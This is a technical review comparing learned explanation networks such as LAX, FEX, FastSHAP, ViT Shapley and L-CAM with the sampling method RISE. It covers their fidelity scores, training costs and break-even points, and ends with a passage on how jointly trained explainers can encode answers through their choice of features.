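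The readout network also took a lot of compute to train. Schulz and colleagues give the training length as 20 epochs in one place and 10 in another. With about 1.3 million training images, that means processing 13 to 26 million noisy images, enough for the per-sample search to produce 130,000 to 260,000 explanations. They recommend the per-sample version. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) also tried both versions and found that the readout network, trained for 10 epochs, produced less clear and less consistent maps than the per-sample search.

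Amortisation error may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, because they differed in other ways. According to the listed settings, the readout version put its noise in an earlier layer of each classifier. The per-sample search also used the true label as its target, even on images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Otherwise, ResNet-50's accuracy on the test images could not have risen from 76.0% without noise to 98.4% after the search at β = 10/k. Schulz and colleagues explain the rise by saying that the noise removes evidence against the target class. But a map for a misclassified image then shows how the model could have been right instead of explaining its mistake. Using the model's own prediction as the target would avoid this. The readout network, by contrast, has to choose the noise without access to the label, and accuracy with its noise was 66.0%.

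The search is still in use in 2026. *TIB* applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by placing a bottleneck in both the image encoder and the text encoder. For each image-caption pair, it makes five copies and takes 10 steps.

### Moving the noise to the pixels

A bottleneck in a middle layer produces a coarse map, because the grid there has far fewer locations than the image has pixels. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its activations fit the Gaussian reference less well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this on a photograph of a broom. As they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer of VGG-16, the overestimate grew, the search removed more and more, and the broom disappeared from the map. Enlarging a grid to fit the input also assumes that the layer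 preserves positions. On film reviews classified by an LSTM, Schulz and colleagues' method gave nearly every word a high score.

Zhang and colleagues' method, InputIBA, finds a mask for the pixels or words themselves in three stages.

1. It finds the per-sample bottleneck in a deep layer, where the Gaussian assumption is reasonable.
2. It looks for noise levels at the input that would produce the same distribution of activations in that layer. A generator network proposes them, and a second network learns to tell the resulting activations from the target ones.
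3. It uses the mask from the second stage to set a new reference distribution, and searches for the final input mask with the usual loss.

Let g be the mask value from the second stage for one pixel, m the final mask value, and s how many standard deviations the pixel lies from its mean. The penalty is

$$D = \ln\frac{1-gm}{1-m} + \frac{(1-m)^2 + m^2(1-g)^2 s^2}{2(1-gm)^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

With g = 0, this is Schulz and colleagues' formula, and a pixel with m = 0.5 and s = 2 has a penalty of 1.18 bits, as in the table above. The penalty falls to 0.12 bits with g = 0.8 and to zero with g = 1. The final search therefore incurs little or no penalty for showing pixels that the second stage marked as important.

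The drawback is that the penalty is no longer an upper bound on the information that passes through. That bound requires the same reference for every image, but here the reference contains the image itself. A pixel with g = 1 can pass almost unchanged with a penalty of zero bits, so the penalty instead measures how far the final mask departs from the earlier one.

InputIBA still scored best on the usual insertion and deletion tests for ImageNet, and its maps fitted hand-drawn boxes more closely than the original method's (0.476 against 0.356 on a measure that also counts scores outside the box). But InputIBA is not amortised, because all three stages run again for every input. One image took 24 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

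Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also add noise to the pixels, but they avoid the Gaussian reference. They borrow a result from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. If γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, the information that a noisy image carries about the original grows at a rate of

$$\frac{dI}{d\gamma} = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{mmse}(\gamma),$$

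where mmse is the smallest average squared error with which any method could recover the original. The error can't be negative, so lowering γ can only reduce the information. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore replace the information penalty with the average of log γ over all pixels. A U-Net, a network that takes an image and outputs a value for each pixel, sets the noise levels.

The penalty, the average of log γ, rises and falls with the information, but not by the same amount. For a single Gaussian pixel with a variance of 1, the information is ½ log₂(1 + γ) bits. Lowering γ from 100 to 1 removes 2.8 bits, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 removes less than 0.01 bits, yet the penalty falls equally in both cases. The penalty also has no lower limit, while the cross-entropy of a fully hidden image is finite. So if nothing restricts the U-Net's output, hiding everything gives the lowest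 loss, and the result depends on when training stops.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, Chen, Li and colleagues started from pure noise and restored pixel values in order of importance until VGG-16 was 90% confident. Their method needed 2.5% of the values, InputIBA 13.2%, Schulz and colleagues' method 16.5% and Integrated Gradients 99.5%. The test favours their method, because it trains its masks to keep the classifier confident when noise fills the rest of the image. A small set of scattered pixels might also produce that confidence through overfitting, because a separate noise level for every pixel gives the search more freedom to overfit than the per-image masks that Dabkowski and Gal warned about.

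The method as described isn't amortised, even though a U-Net produces the mask. The published procedure trains the U-Net on a single image and its label until it converges. A second network, which estimates the errors in the formula above, also trains on that one image. A U-Net could in principle learn from a whole dataset and then explain new images in one pass.

### LAX: a heatmap from the classifier's own features

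*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) returns to a trained explainer. Its method, LAX, adds a small convolutional network to a frozen classifier. One training step works as follows.

1. The classifier's feature extractor processes the image. For a ResNet18 trained on small images of digits, this gives a grid of 8 × 8 locations with 512 channels.
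2. The explainer turns these features into one number between 0 and 1 for each location.
3. LAX enlarges this heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies the image by it.
4. The frozen classifier processes the masked image and predicts a class.
5. The loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction plus a weighted entropy penalty on the heatmap, and its gradient updates only the explainer.

LAX gives the user the prediction and the heatmap in the same forward pass, with very little extra computation. Singh and colleagues say that LAX works on top of any black-box model, but it needs the model's internal features and, during training, its gradients. Unlike VIBI, LAX has no approximator, so the classifier itself has to classify the masked image.

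The cross-entropy uses the true label, not the classifier's own prediction. This may matter little on training images, because a ResNet18 trained for 500 epochs probably classifies nearly all of them correctly. But if the classifier gets an image wrong, the loss favours a heatmap that leads it to the true label, as in Schulz and colleagues' search.

### What the entropy penalty favours

Singh and colleagues start from the bottleneck objective and replace I(x;t) with an entropy. If M_j is the heatmap value at location j, they compute

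$$P_j = \frac{\exp(M_j/t)}{\sum_i \exp(M_i/t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j,$$

with a temperature t of 0.5. (Here t is a number, not the masked input.) They chose this penalty over one on the sum of the mask values because it gave sharper heatmaps.

The entropy is a poor measure of how much information the masked image contains. It ignores the content of the image, and it doesn't always rise with the size of the visible area. Here it is for an 8 × 8 heatmap in which every location is either fully visible or fully hidden:

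| Visible locations | 0 | 1 | 13 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in nats | 4.16 | 4.04 | 3.68 | 3.83 | 4.16 |

A fully visible image and a blank one have the same penalty, because in both cases all locations are equal. The penalty is lowest when about a fifth of the image is visible, because heatmap values are limited to between 0 and 1. A visible location contributes exp(1/0.5), only 7.4 times the exp(0) of a hidden one, so a single visible location can't dominate the sum. Halving the temperature would move the minimum to about 6% visible. The temperature therefore helps set the size of the explanation, much as π does in Paranjape and colleagues' method.

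The reported heatmaps fit this calculation. On the digits, LAX marked an average of 20.5% of the pixels as important, almost exactly the share that minimises the penalty. The match may be partly coincidence, since the digits might cover about that much of the image. The share was 26.5% on photographs of birds and 33.7% on CIFAR-10, where Singh and colleagues gave the penalty less weight and used a lower threshold.

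### LAX's scores

Singh and colleagues also propose a new measure, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), because insertion and deletion scores don't always reveal when a mask is too large. In their example, two masks for the same digit had nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, although one covered 25% of the image and the other 89%. Their MSI scores were 0.617 and −0.019, respectively.

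Computing MSI starts with choosing a threshold that divides the heatmap into important and unimportant pixels. The first term is the classifier's accuracy on the important pixels alone minus its accuracy on the rest. The second term compares accuracy as the important pixels appear in order with accuracy as they disappear. MSI is the average of these two terms minus the share of the image marked important.

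They also compute insertion and deletion in two ways. The version "by value" adds or removes all pixels whose heatmap value lies above a falling threshold. The version "by rank" adds or removes a fixed percentage of pixels at each step, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' original measures. Both track accuracy, not the probability of one class. These are the results for ResNet18:

| Dataset and method | Insertion by value | Deletion by value | Insertion by rank | Deletion by rank | MSI |
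|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LAX | 0.917 | 0.142 | 0.906 | 0.162 | 0.582 |
| Digits, Grad-CAM | 0.744 | 0.250 | 0.816 | 0.198 | 0.091 |
| Birds, LAX | 0.767 | 0.415 | 0.772 | 0.317 | 0.180 |
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.768 | 0.284 | −0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, LAX | 0.739 | 0.581 | 0.735 | 0.423 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.637 | 0.384 | 0.668 | 0.339 | −0.225 |

LAX clearly wins on the digits, which Singh and colleagues placed at random positions on noisy backgrounds. On the birds, its lead on insertion almost disappears when both methods show the same number of pixels, and Finer-CAM, a newer relative of Grad-CAM, is slightly ahead of both at 0.774. Insertion by value favours heatmaps with many values close to 1, because most of the important region then appears in the first few steps.

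On CIFAR-10, LAX is better on insertion and much worse on deletion. Singh and colleagues suggest that these photographs contain several regions that are each enough for a correct prediction, so removing one leaves the others. That is plausible, but deleting the same number of pixels by Grad-CAM's ranking hurt accuracy more on the same photographs. A simpler explanation is that LAX's loss rewards the explainer when the visible part is enough for a correct prediction, but has no term for whether the hidden part is also enough, as Dabkowski and Gal's loss did. The pattern was similar for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where LAX did best on insertion, and attention rollout, which traces the model's attention weights from layer to layer, did better on deletion.

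LAX has the highest MSI on all three datasets, but it is trained for what MSI measures, accurate predictions from a compact mask. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy part of MSI is lower for LAX (0.345) than for Grad-CAM (0.374). LAX scores higher overall only because MSI subtracts a penalty for mask size, which is 0.337 for LAX and 0.599 for Grad-CAM. Both penalties depend on a threshold of 0.4 that Singh and colleagues chose for this dataset. Grad-CAM's values aren't meant to be compared with a fixed threshold, so rescaling them could change its MSI without changing its ranking of the pixels.

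Singh and colleagues compared LAX only with methods that read gradients, activations or attention weights, not with RISE, VIBI or the readout bottleneck. They also give no scores for LAX without its entropy penalty. The results therefore show that a small trained network can compete with Grad-CAM, but not that the bottleneck is the reason.

### Rebuilding the input before classifying it

LAX multiplies the image by its heatmap, so the classifier receives out-of-distribution inputs during training. TimeX++, Zheng and colleagues' method for time series, uses a generator network to try to avoid this. A transformer reads the series and outputs a probability for each variable at each time point. TimeX++ samples a hard mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, but computes the gradient as if the mask were continuous. The generator produces a new series from the original series and the mask.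 One part of the loss keeps the new series close to a copy of the original in which background values drawn from the dataset replace the hidden points, and another keeps its distribution close to that of realistic data. The black-box classifier must also give the new series the same label as the original.

Producing a new explanation requires only the transformer. On data from an industrial boiler, TimeX++ was about 4,000 times as fast as Dynamask, which optimises a separate mask for each series. Its masks also matched the known important time points better than those of six other methods on all four artificial datasets and on electrocardiograms, measured by area under the precision-recall curve.

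The electrocardiogram score may be weak evidence about the classifier, though. Zheng and colleagues removed the requirement that the label stay the same, which is the only part of the loss that involves the classifier. The score fell only from 0.660 to 0.621, still well above the best competing method's 0.472. A mask network that had learned nothing about the classifier's predictions could therefore find the right parts of a heartbeat, presumably because they stand out from the rest of the signal. The artificial data provide better evidence, because the same change cut the score from 0.891 to 0.225 on one of those datasets and from 0.759 to 0.095 on another.

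## How do learned explainers compare with RISE in cost and fidelity?

Once trained, a learned explainer usually explains a prediction hundreds of times faster than RISE. But training can take as much computation as several thousand RISE explanations, so a learned explainer saves computation overall only for users with many predictions to explain. In the comparisons below, learned explainers mostly score as well as RISE or better. But some of those comparisons ran RISE with far fewer masks than Petsiuk and colleagues used, and none of the comparisons included an explainer trained with an information bottleneck.

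### When does training pay for itself?

A learned explainer needs one forward pass per explanation, and RISE needs N passes for N masks. The total cost also includes training. If we measure everything in forward passes of the black-box model, a learned explainer becomes cheaper overall after

$$M = \frac{R\,n\,e\,c}{N-1}$$

explanations. Here n is the number of training inputs, e is the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data), c is the cost of processing one training input once, and R is the number of training runs.

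Suppose a VIBI-style explainer trains on 100,000 images for 50 epochs, and the explainer and approximator are each as large as the black-box model. Each training step runs both networks forwards and backwards. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so c is 6. One training run takes 100,000 × 50 × 6 = 30 million forward passes, and RISE with 4,000 masks could explain 7,500 images with the same computation. Getting the black-box model's outputs for the training images adds only 0.3%.

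The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Training passes | RISE masks | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 million | 4,000 | 7,500 |
| RISE uses 8,000 masks | 30 million | 8,000 | 3,750 |
| RISE uses 100 masks | 30 million | 100 | 303,000 |
| Both networks are a tenth of the size | 3 million | 4,000 | 750 |
| Five values of β, five runs each | 750 million | 4,000 | 188,000 |

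With 100 masks, RISE's sampling error would be about six times as large as with 4,000, so that row doesn't compare equally good explanations. The last row shows how much compute tuning can take. A user who wants to know whether the compression term helps at all has to do most of those 25 runs.

The count also starts again whenever the black-box model changes, because the explainer has to be retrained, while RISE works on the new model immediately. If the developers update the model every month, the explainer in the first row has to produce about 250 explanations a day to break even. Starting from the previous explainer's weights would probably shorten the retraining, but someone would still have to validate the result.

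For users who can reach a model only through a paid interface, the number of queries may matter more than computation. Training VIBI takes 100,000 queries regardless of the number of epochs or tuning runs, and RISE would use that many to produce 25 explanations. Explainers that run the black-box model on masked inputs during training don't have this advantage.

Memory is less of a problem for RISE than for training a learned explainer, because RISE can process its masks in small batches and keep a running total, while training has to hold both networks and their intermediate activations in memory at once.

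### FEX

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, train a network called FEX that outputs a probability of keeping each patch of an image. For each training image, FEX draws several masks m from these probabilities, runs the black-box model on the masked images, and gives each mask the reward

$$\frac{f(x \odot m)}{|m|},$$

where |m| is the number of visible patches. It then uses a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, to make a mask more likely if its reward was higher than expected. A second network learns what reward to expect, which reduces the noise that makes REINFORCE unstable. FEX needs no gradients from the black-box model, no approximator and no scores from another explanation method.

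FEX's reward favours a small set of patches that is enough for the prediction, although Pan and colleagues present the method as approximating an average over all possible masks, like RISE's, with each mask weighted by its reward. In the example of the dog photograph, a mask that shows only the face has a reward of 0.7, and one that shows the face and body has a reward of 0.9/2 = 0.45. Always showing the face alone therefore gives the highest expected reward, whereas the weighted average would give the face 0.75, the body 0.51, and the grass and sky 0.39 each. Other terms in the loss and only one epoch of training may keep FEX from converging on a single mask.

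The main test used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Pan and colleagues ran RISE with only 100 masks. They hid patches in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, once starting with the most important patches and once with the least important. Starting with the least important is much like insertion.

| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
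|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 |
| RISE, 100 masks | 0.504 | 0.723 |
| AttLRP, which uses the model's internals | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Random order | 0.635 | 0.579 |

FEX clearly beats RISE when the most important patches are removed first. When the least important are removed first, FEX trained on the full training set is only slightly ahead, and RISE beats the version trained on 50,000 images. RISE's maps also overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines less than random maps did (0.302 against 0.324), which suggests they contained a lot of sampling noise. We can't tell from these results how FEX compares with RISE at 4,000 or 8,000 masks.

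The cost comparison has the same problem. FEX took 7 seconds to explain 1,000 images and RISE took 260 seconds, but RISE would have taken nearly three hours with 4,000 masks. FEX used 2.0 gigabytes of memory and RISE used 15.9, though RISE would probably have used less with smaller batches.

Like FEX, *TVE* (2023) proposes a learned explainer for images and compares it with RISE at a low mask count. It ran RISE with 50 masks and KernelSHAP with 25.

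### One mask for every class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a network that outputs a separate mask for every class in one forward pass. They designed it for photographs that contain several kinds of object. The loss has four parts:

- The classifier should recognise the correct classes in the visible part of the image.
- Its predictions for the hidden part should be as close to uniform as possible.
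- The masks should be small, within limits the user sets.
- The masks should be smooth.

Training requires the true labels and the classifier's gradients. Unlike LAX's loss, the loss here includes a term for the hidden part of the input, so it discourages masks that hide a second region sufficient for the classification.

Stalder and colleagues compared their network with RISE on the photo datasets PASCAL VOC and COCO, using the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Most of their scores measure how well a mask matches hand-drawn object outlines, and their network beat RISE on all four of these, on both datasets and with both classifiers. They didn't report insertion or deletion scores, or how many masks they used for RISE.

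The outline scores are weak evidence about fidelity, partly because a classifier may rely on the background. On VOC with VGG-16, the learned explainer's masks agreed with the outlines on 74.6% of the pixels and RISE's on 57.0%, but an empty mask would have scored 66.3%. On COCO, an empty mask would have scored 70.4%, higher than either method. The scores also use the raw mask values, so RISE loses points for giving irrelevant regions values well above zero, even if it ranks the regions correctly.

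Another test did use the classifier. For images that contained a given class, Stalder and colleagues applied either the mask for that class or the mask for a different one. They then recorded VGG-16's average probability, in per cent, for the class in the image:

| Class in the image | No mask | Right mask, learned | Right mask, RISE | Wrong masks, learned | Wrong masks, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
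| Bottle | 20.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Car | 70.5 | 62.9 | 56.7 | 6.8 | 31.7 |
| Cat | 72.8 | 60.6 | 49.6 | 6.1 | 38.8 |
| Dog | 58.0 | 57.6 | 45.1 | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Person | 69.4 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 6.9 | 52.9 |

The learned masks preserved the right class better in four of the five rows, and they were far more specific to one class. With RISE's masks for the wrong classes, VGG-16 still assigned an average probability of 53% to the person class. Part of the gap may come from the scale of the scores, because the test cut each mask at fixed values from 0.1 to 0.9.

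### FastSHAP and KernelSHAP

FastSHAP aims at a known target, the Shapley values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, start from the regression that KernelSHAP solves for each input and train one network to solve it for all inputs. If v(S) is the model's output when only the chunks in S are visible, and φᵢ(x) is the network's score for chunk i, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\right)^2\right].$$

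The average is over inputs, classes and random sets S, which are drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible network and scores that add up to v(all) − v(∅), minimizing the loss gives the exact Shapley values. The loss uses only the model's outputs on masked inputs, although Pan and colleagues list FastSHAP among the methods that learn from another explainer's scores. Jethani and colleagues usually compute v with an approximator, which they call a surrogate.

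The FastSHAP paper didn't test RISE. On three tabular datasets about people, companies and news articles, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to get as close to the true Shapley values as FastSHAP did in one pass. A better sampling method needed only 200 to 500 runs by averaging over orderings of the features and pairing each ordering with its reverse. So some of FastSHAP's apparent advantage depends on which sampling method it is compared with.

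True Shapley values would take too long to compute for images, so *FastSHAP* reports the accuracy of a separate evaluation model as it sees more or fewer of the important pixels. The black-box model was a ResNet-50. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, pixels removed (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, pixels added (higher is better) | Imagenette, pixels removed | Imagenette, pixels added |
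|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden pixels set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

KernelSHAP with the surrogate is the fairer comparison because it estimates the same Shapley values as FastSHAP. FastSHAP scores better when the test removes pixels and worse when the test adds them, and a difference in target can't explain this mixed result. KernelSHAP's maps were noisy, and FastSHAP's network may have smoothed out some of that noise by learning from many images.

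Jethani and colleagues also trained FastSHAP on less data. With a quarter of the Imagenette images, about 2,400, it still beat most of the other methods, and with a tenth it remained competitive. A user may therefore be able to train an explainer on far fewer than 100,000 images, at least for a classifier with ten classes.

### ViT Shapley and RISE with 2,000 masks

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) extends this approach to vision transformers and includes RISE as a baseline with 2,000 masks. Its method, ViT Shapley, fine-tunes the classifier to handle missing patches, then trains an explainer with the FastSHAP loss. The experiments use Imagenette, MURA X-rays, and pet photographs.

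| Dataset | Deletion, ViT Shapley | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, ViT Shapley | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.691 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| MURA | 0.307 | 0.573 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Pets | 0.388 | 0.505 | 0.945 | 0.946 |

ViT Shapley scores clearly better than RISE on deletion. On insertion, it scores slightly better on two datasets and ties with RISE on the pets dataset. The test probably favored ViT Shapley somewhat, because it relied on the fine-tuned classifier used to train that explainer, while RISE hid patches by setting their pixels to zero.

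RISE may also suit these classifiers poorly. When patches disappeared from the Imagenette pictures in random order, the classifier's probability for the right class averaged 0.951 over the whole process. RISE's masks show about half the patches, so that probability would have been close to 1 under nearly every mask. That leaves little variation to measure, as with the picture of several goldfish. ViT Shapley's training uses more masks that show very few patches, where each patch can make a bigger difference. Running RISE with fewer visible patches would test this explanation.

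The same study reports a third measure, faithfulness, which is the correlation between the total score of a set of patches and the drop in the model's output when those patches are removed. On Imagenette, ViT Shapley had a faithfulness of 0.711 and RISE 0.704. But SmoothGrad, a gradient method that did no better than random on insertion and deletion, had 0.703. If a method gives every patch a positive score, the total score and the drop in output both rise with the number of patches removed, regardless of which patches matter. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that such a method found the right patches.

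For classes other than the correct one, RISE's faithfulness falls to −0.681, while ViT Shapley's is 0.672. Removing patches tends to raise the probability of a wrong class, but the sum of RISE's scores increases with every patch included. Subtracting the average from RISE's scores, as Koprolin and colleagues did for weather forecasts, would remove much of this mismatch.

ViT Shapley's estimates were about as accurate as those KernelSHAP produced after 120,000 model runs per image. But KernelSHAP had a better (lower) deletion score on Imagenette, 0.589 against ViT Shapley's 0.691, so it may still give a better explanation when a user has time for a long computation on one image.

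### RISE with its original mask counts

In *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022) ran RISE with 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, the same numbers Petsiuk and colleagues used. Their own method, L-CAM, trains a small layer that combines the classifier's last feature maps into a heatmap. The loss, much like Dabkowski and Gal's, is the cross-entropy for the classifier's own predicted class plus penalties on the heatmap's size and roughness. L-CAM needs access to the feature maps and, during training, to gradients.

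The test multiplies an image by its heatmap and runs the classifier on the result. "Drop" is the average percentage fall in the probability of the predicted class, with increases counted as zero. "Rise" is the percentage of images for which the probability increased. Gkartzonika and colleagues ran the test with the whole heatmap, with only its highest-scoring half, and with only the top 15%.

| Classifier and method | Drop, whole | Rise, whole | Drop, top 50% | Rise, top 50% | Drop, top 15% | Rise, top 15% |
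|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, RISE | 8.74 | 51.30 | 42.42 | 17.55 | 78.70 | 4.45 |
| VGG-16, L-CAM | 12.15 | 40.95 | 37.37 | 20.25 | 74.23 | 4.45 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 11.12 | 46.15 | 36.31 | 21.55 | 82.05 | 3.20 |
| ResNet-50, L-CAM | 11.09 | 43.75 | 29.12 | 24.10 | 79.41 | 3.90 |

When the whole heatmap is used to mask the image, RISE does better than L-CAM on VGG-16, and the two are close on ResNet-50. L-CAM does better when only the highest-scoring half of the pixels stays visible, and mostly still does at 15%. RISE's advantage with the whole heatmap may come from leaving more of the image visible, since a heatmap with a value of 1 everywhere would cause no drop in confidence.

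The VGG-16 result also depends on the resolution. The version of L-CAM in the table has a 7 × 7 grid, like RISE's masks. A version with a 14 × 14 grid scored worse than RISE on both measures for the top half.

Gkartzonika and colleagues also trained L-CAM without its plain size penalty and its roughness penalty. On ResNet-50, this raised the drop for the top half from 29.12% to 39.90%, making L-CAM worse than RISE on this measure, whereas it was better with the penalties.

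*T-TAME* (2024) uses feature maps from three layers instead of one and finds the same pattern on VGG-16. With the whole heatmap, RISE is slightly ahead, with a drop of 8.74% against T-TAME's 9.33%. With the top half, T-TAME is ahead, with a drop of 36.50% against 42.42%. T-TAME's settings were chosen by the drop and rise for the top 15% on separate validation images, which may have helped it on related measures.

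### Measured break-even points

Several of these studies report training times, so we can replace the assumed numbers in the break-even formula with measurements. For Stalder and colleagues' class masks, the supplement to *What You See is What You Classify* gives training times of up to 12 hours for VOC and 2 days for COCO.

| Learned explainer and dataset | Sampling method | Training | Sampling, per image | Learned, per image | Break-even |
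|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class masks, VOC, VGG-16 | RISE | 12 hours | 21.6 s | 0.04 s | 2,000 |
| Class masks, COCO, VGG-16 | RISE | 48 hours | 21.6 s | 0.03 s | 8,000 |
| FEX, ImageNet | RISE, 100 masks | 5 hours | 0.26 s | 0.007 s | 71,000 |
| ViT Shapley, Imagenette | RISE, 2,000 masks | 19 hours | 8.2 s | 0.01 s | 8,300 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | KernelSHAP | 11.6 hours | 27 s | 0.002 s | 1,500 |
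| FastSHAP, Imagenette | KernelSHAP | 2.4 hours | 65 s | 0.002 s | 130 |

FEX has the highest break-even point because RISE took so little compute with 100 masks. With 4,000 masks, FEX would break even at about 1,700 images. For ViT Shapley, training used two GPUs and the timing test used one, so the break-even point in GPU time is nearer 17,000 images. The timing test also used different batch sizes for the two methods.

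Training can take a lot of computation even on a small dataset. ViT Shapley trained on only 9,469 Imagenette images, but with 100 epochs and 32 masks per image in each epoch, it needed about 30 million runs of the classifier. That doesn't include fine-tuning the classifier beforehand. None of the training times in the table includes a search for good settings.

L-CAM's training ran for 7 epochs on VGG-16 and 25 on ResNet-50. If each epoch covered all 1.3 million ImageNet training images at about three passes per image, training used roughly as much compute as 6,800 RISE explanations for VGG-16 and 12,000 for ResNet-50.

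Training an explainer to save time is much harder to justify when a fast method that reads the model's internals, such as Grad-CAM, is available. Grad-CAM took about 0.02 seconds per image in Jethani and colleagues' tests. FastSHAP would have to explain about 560,000 Imagenette images, or 2 million CIFAR-10 images, before its total time, including training, fell below Grad-CAM's. Users with access to gradients would therefore have reason to train an explainer only if it gave better explanations.

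The choice also depends on how soon each explanation is needed. A doctor waiting for an explanation of one X-ray may value getting it in 10 milliseconds, however long the explainer took to train. Someone auditing 500 decisions overnight can use RISE, which needs no training.

### Why the measure can decide the winner

RISE estimates a region's average effect across many random masks, while many learned explainers search for a small set of regions that is sufficient for the prediction. Because these targets differ, the two methods can rank regions differently even with unlimited computation.

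Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and we divide it into four regions: the left head, left body, right head and right body. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one whole dog is visible, 0.6 if a head is visible but no whole dog is, and 0.1 if no head is visible. With enough masks, RISE gives each head a score of 0.79 and each body 0.66, so it ranks both heads above both bodies. An explainer that selects the best two regions picks one whole dog. Suppose it picks the left dog and ranks the right head third.

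| Test and ranking | 0 regions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, RISE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, small sufficient set | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Deletion, RISE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, small sufficient set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The sufficient set does better on insertion because one whole dog appears after two steps. RISE does better on deletion, where a lower area under the curve is better, because removing both heads leaves the classifier nothing to recognise. Neither ranking is wrong. A user who wants to know what would be enough for this prediction needs a sufficient set, while RISE is more useful here for finding what would have to be removed to change it.

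L-CAM's results fit this account, since keeping only the top half of a heatmap tests whether those pixels are sufficient. FEX's results fit less well, because its reward favours small sufficient sets, yet its biggest lead over RISE came when the most important patches were removed first. Noise from using only 100 masks, or a classifier that stays confident with half the image hidden, could have hurt RISE enough to outweigh the difference in targets.

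### Bottleneck explainers have not faced the same test

The studies that introduced VIBI, the readout bottleneck and LAX did not compare them with RISE, although Bang and colleagues did compare VIBI with two other sampling methods, LIME and SHAP. FEX, L-CAM and the Shapley explainers, which are also trained networks, can match or beat RISE on some measures, but their training objectives are different, so their results don't apply to VIBI or LAX.

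VIBI also looks for a small set of features that is sufficient, so it should do better on insertion than on deletion. But insertion tests features on the black-box model itself, and the words VIBI chose did poorly when Vo and colleagues tested them that way.

A direct comparison on a small image classifier would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train VIBI several times with the compression penalty and several times without it, and run RISE twice with at least 4,000 masks. Scoring all the maps by insertion and deletion on the classifier itself would separate the effect of compression from the effect of training an explainer at all.

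## How can an explainer pass on the answer through its choice of features?

An explainer that trains together with an approximator can encode the answer in its choice of features. Suppose an explainer for the film classifier shows only the first word of a review if the classifier calls it positive, and only the second word if the classifier calls it negative. For "The acting was wonderful" the user sees "The", and for "The plot was awful" the user sees "plot". The approximator can use the position alone, predicting "positive" when the first word is visible and "negative" when the second is. Its predictions then match the classifier's on every review, so fidelity measured with the approximator is 100%, but the user learns nothing from the explanations.

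This is encoding, and it lowers the training loss. If the approximator can predict the classifier's output with 90% accuracy from the most informative word in each review, the prediction loss averages 0.33 nats. The code brings the loss to zero, because the explainer has the whole review as its input and only needs to pass on one bit.

A code can also use the words themselves. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an explainer that shows a full stop for a positive prediction and a comma for a negative one. L2X's approximator for film reviews ignores word order, but it could still learn this code.

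### One feature can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trace the problem to joint training. Methods like L2X train the explainer and the approximator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\right],$$

where s is the explainer's selection, m(x, s) is the input with every hidden feature masked, q is the approximator and R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of visible features. L2X sets a fixed limit on that number instead of a penalty. In both cases, the approximator trains only on masks that the explainer produces. If the position of the visible feature happens to correlate with the class, the approximator lowers its loss by using the position. The explainer can then lower the loss further by strengthening the correlation.

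Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to the joint objective never selects more than one feature per input.

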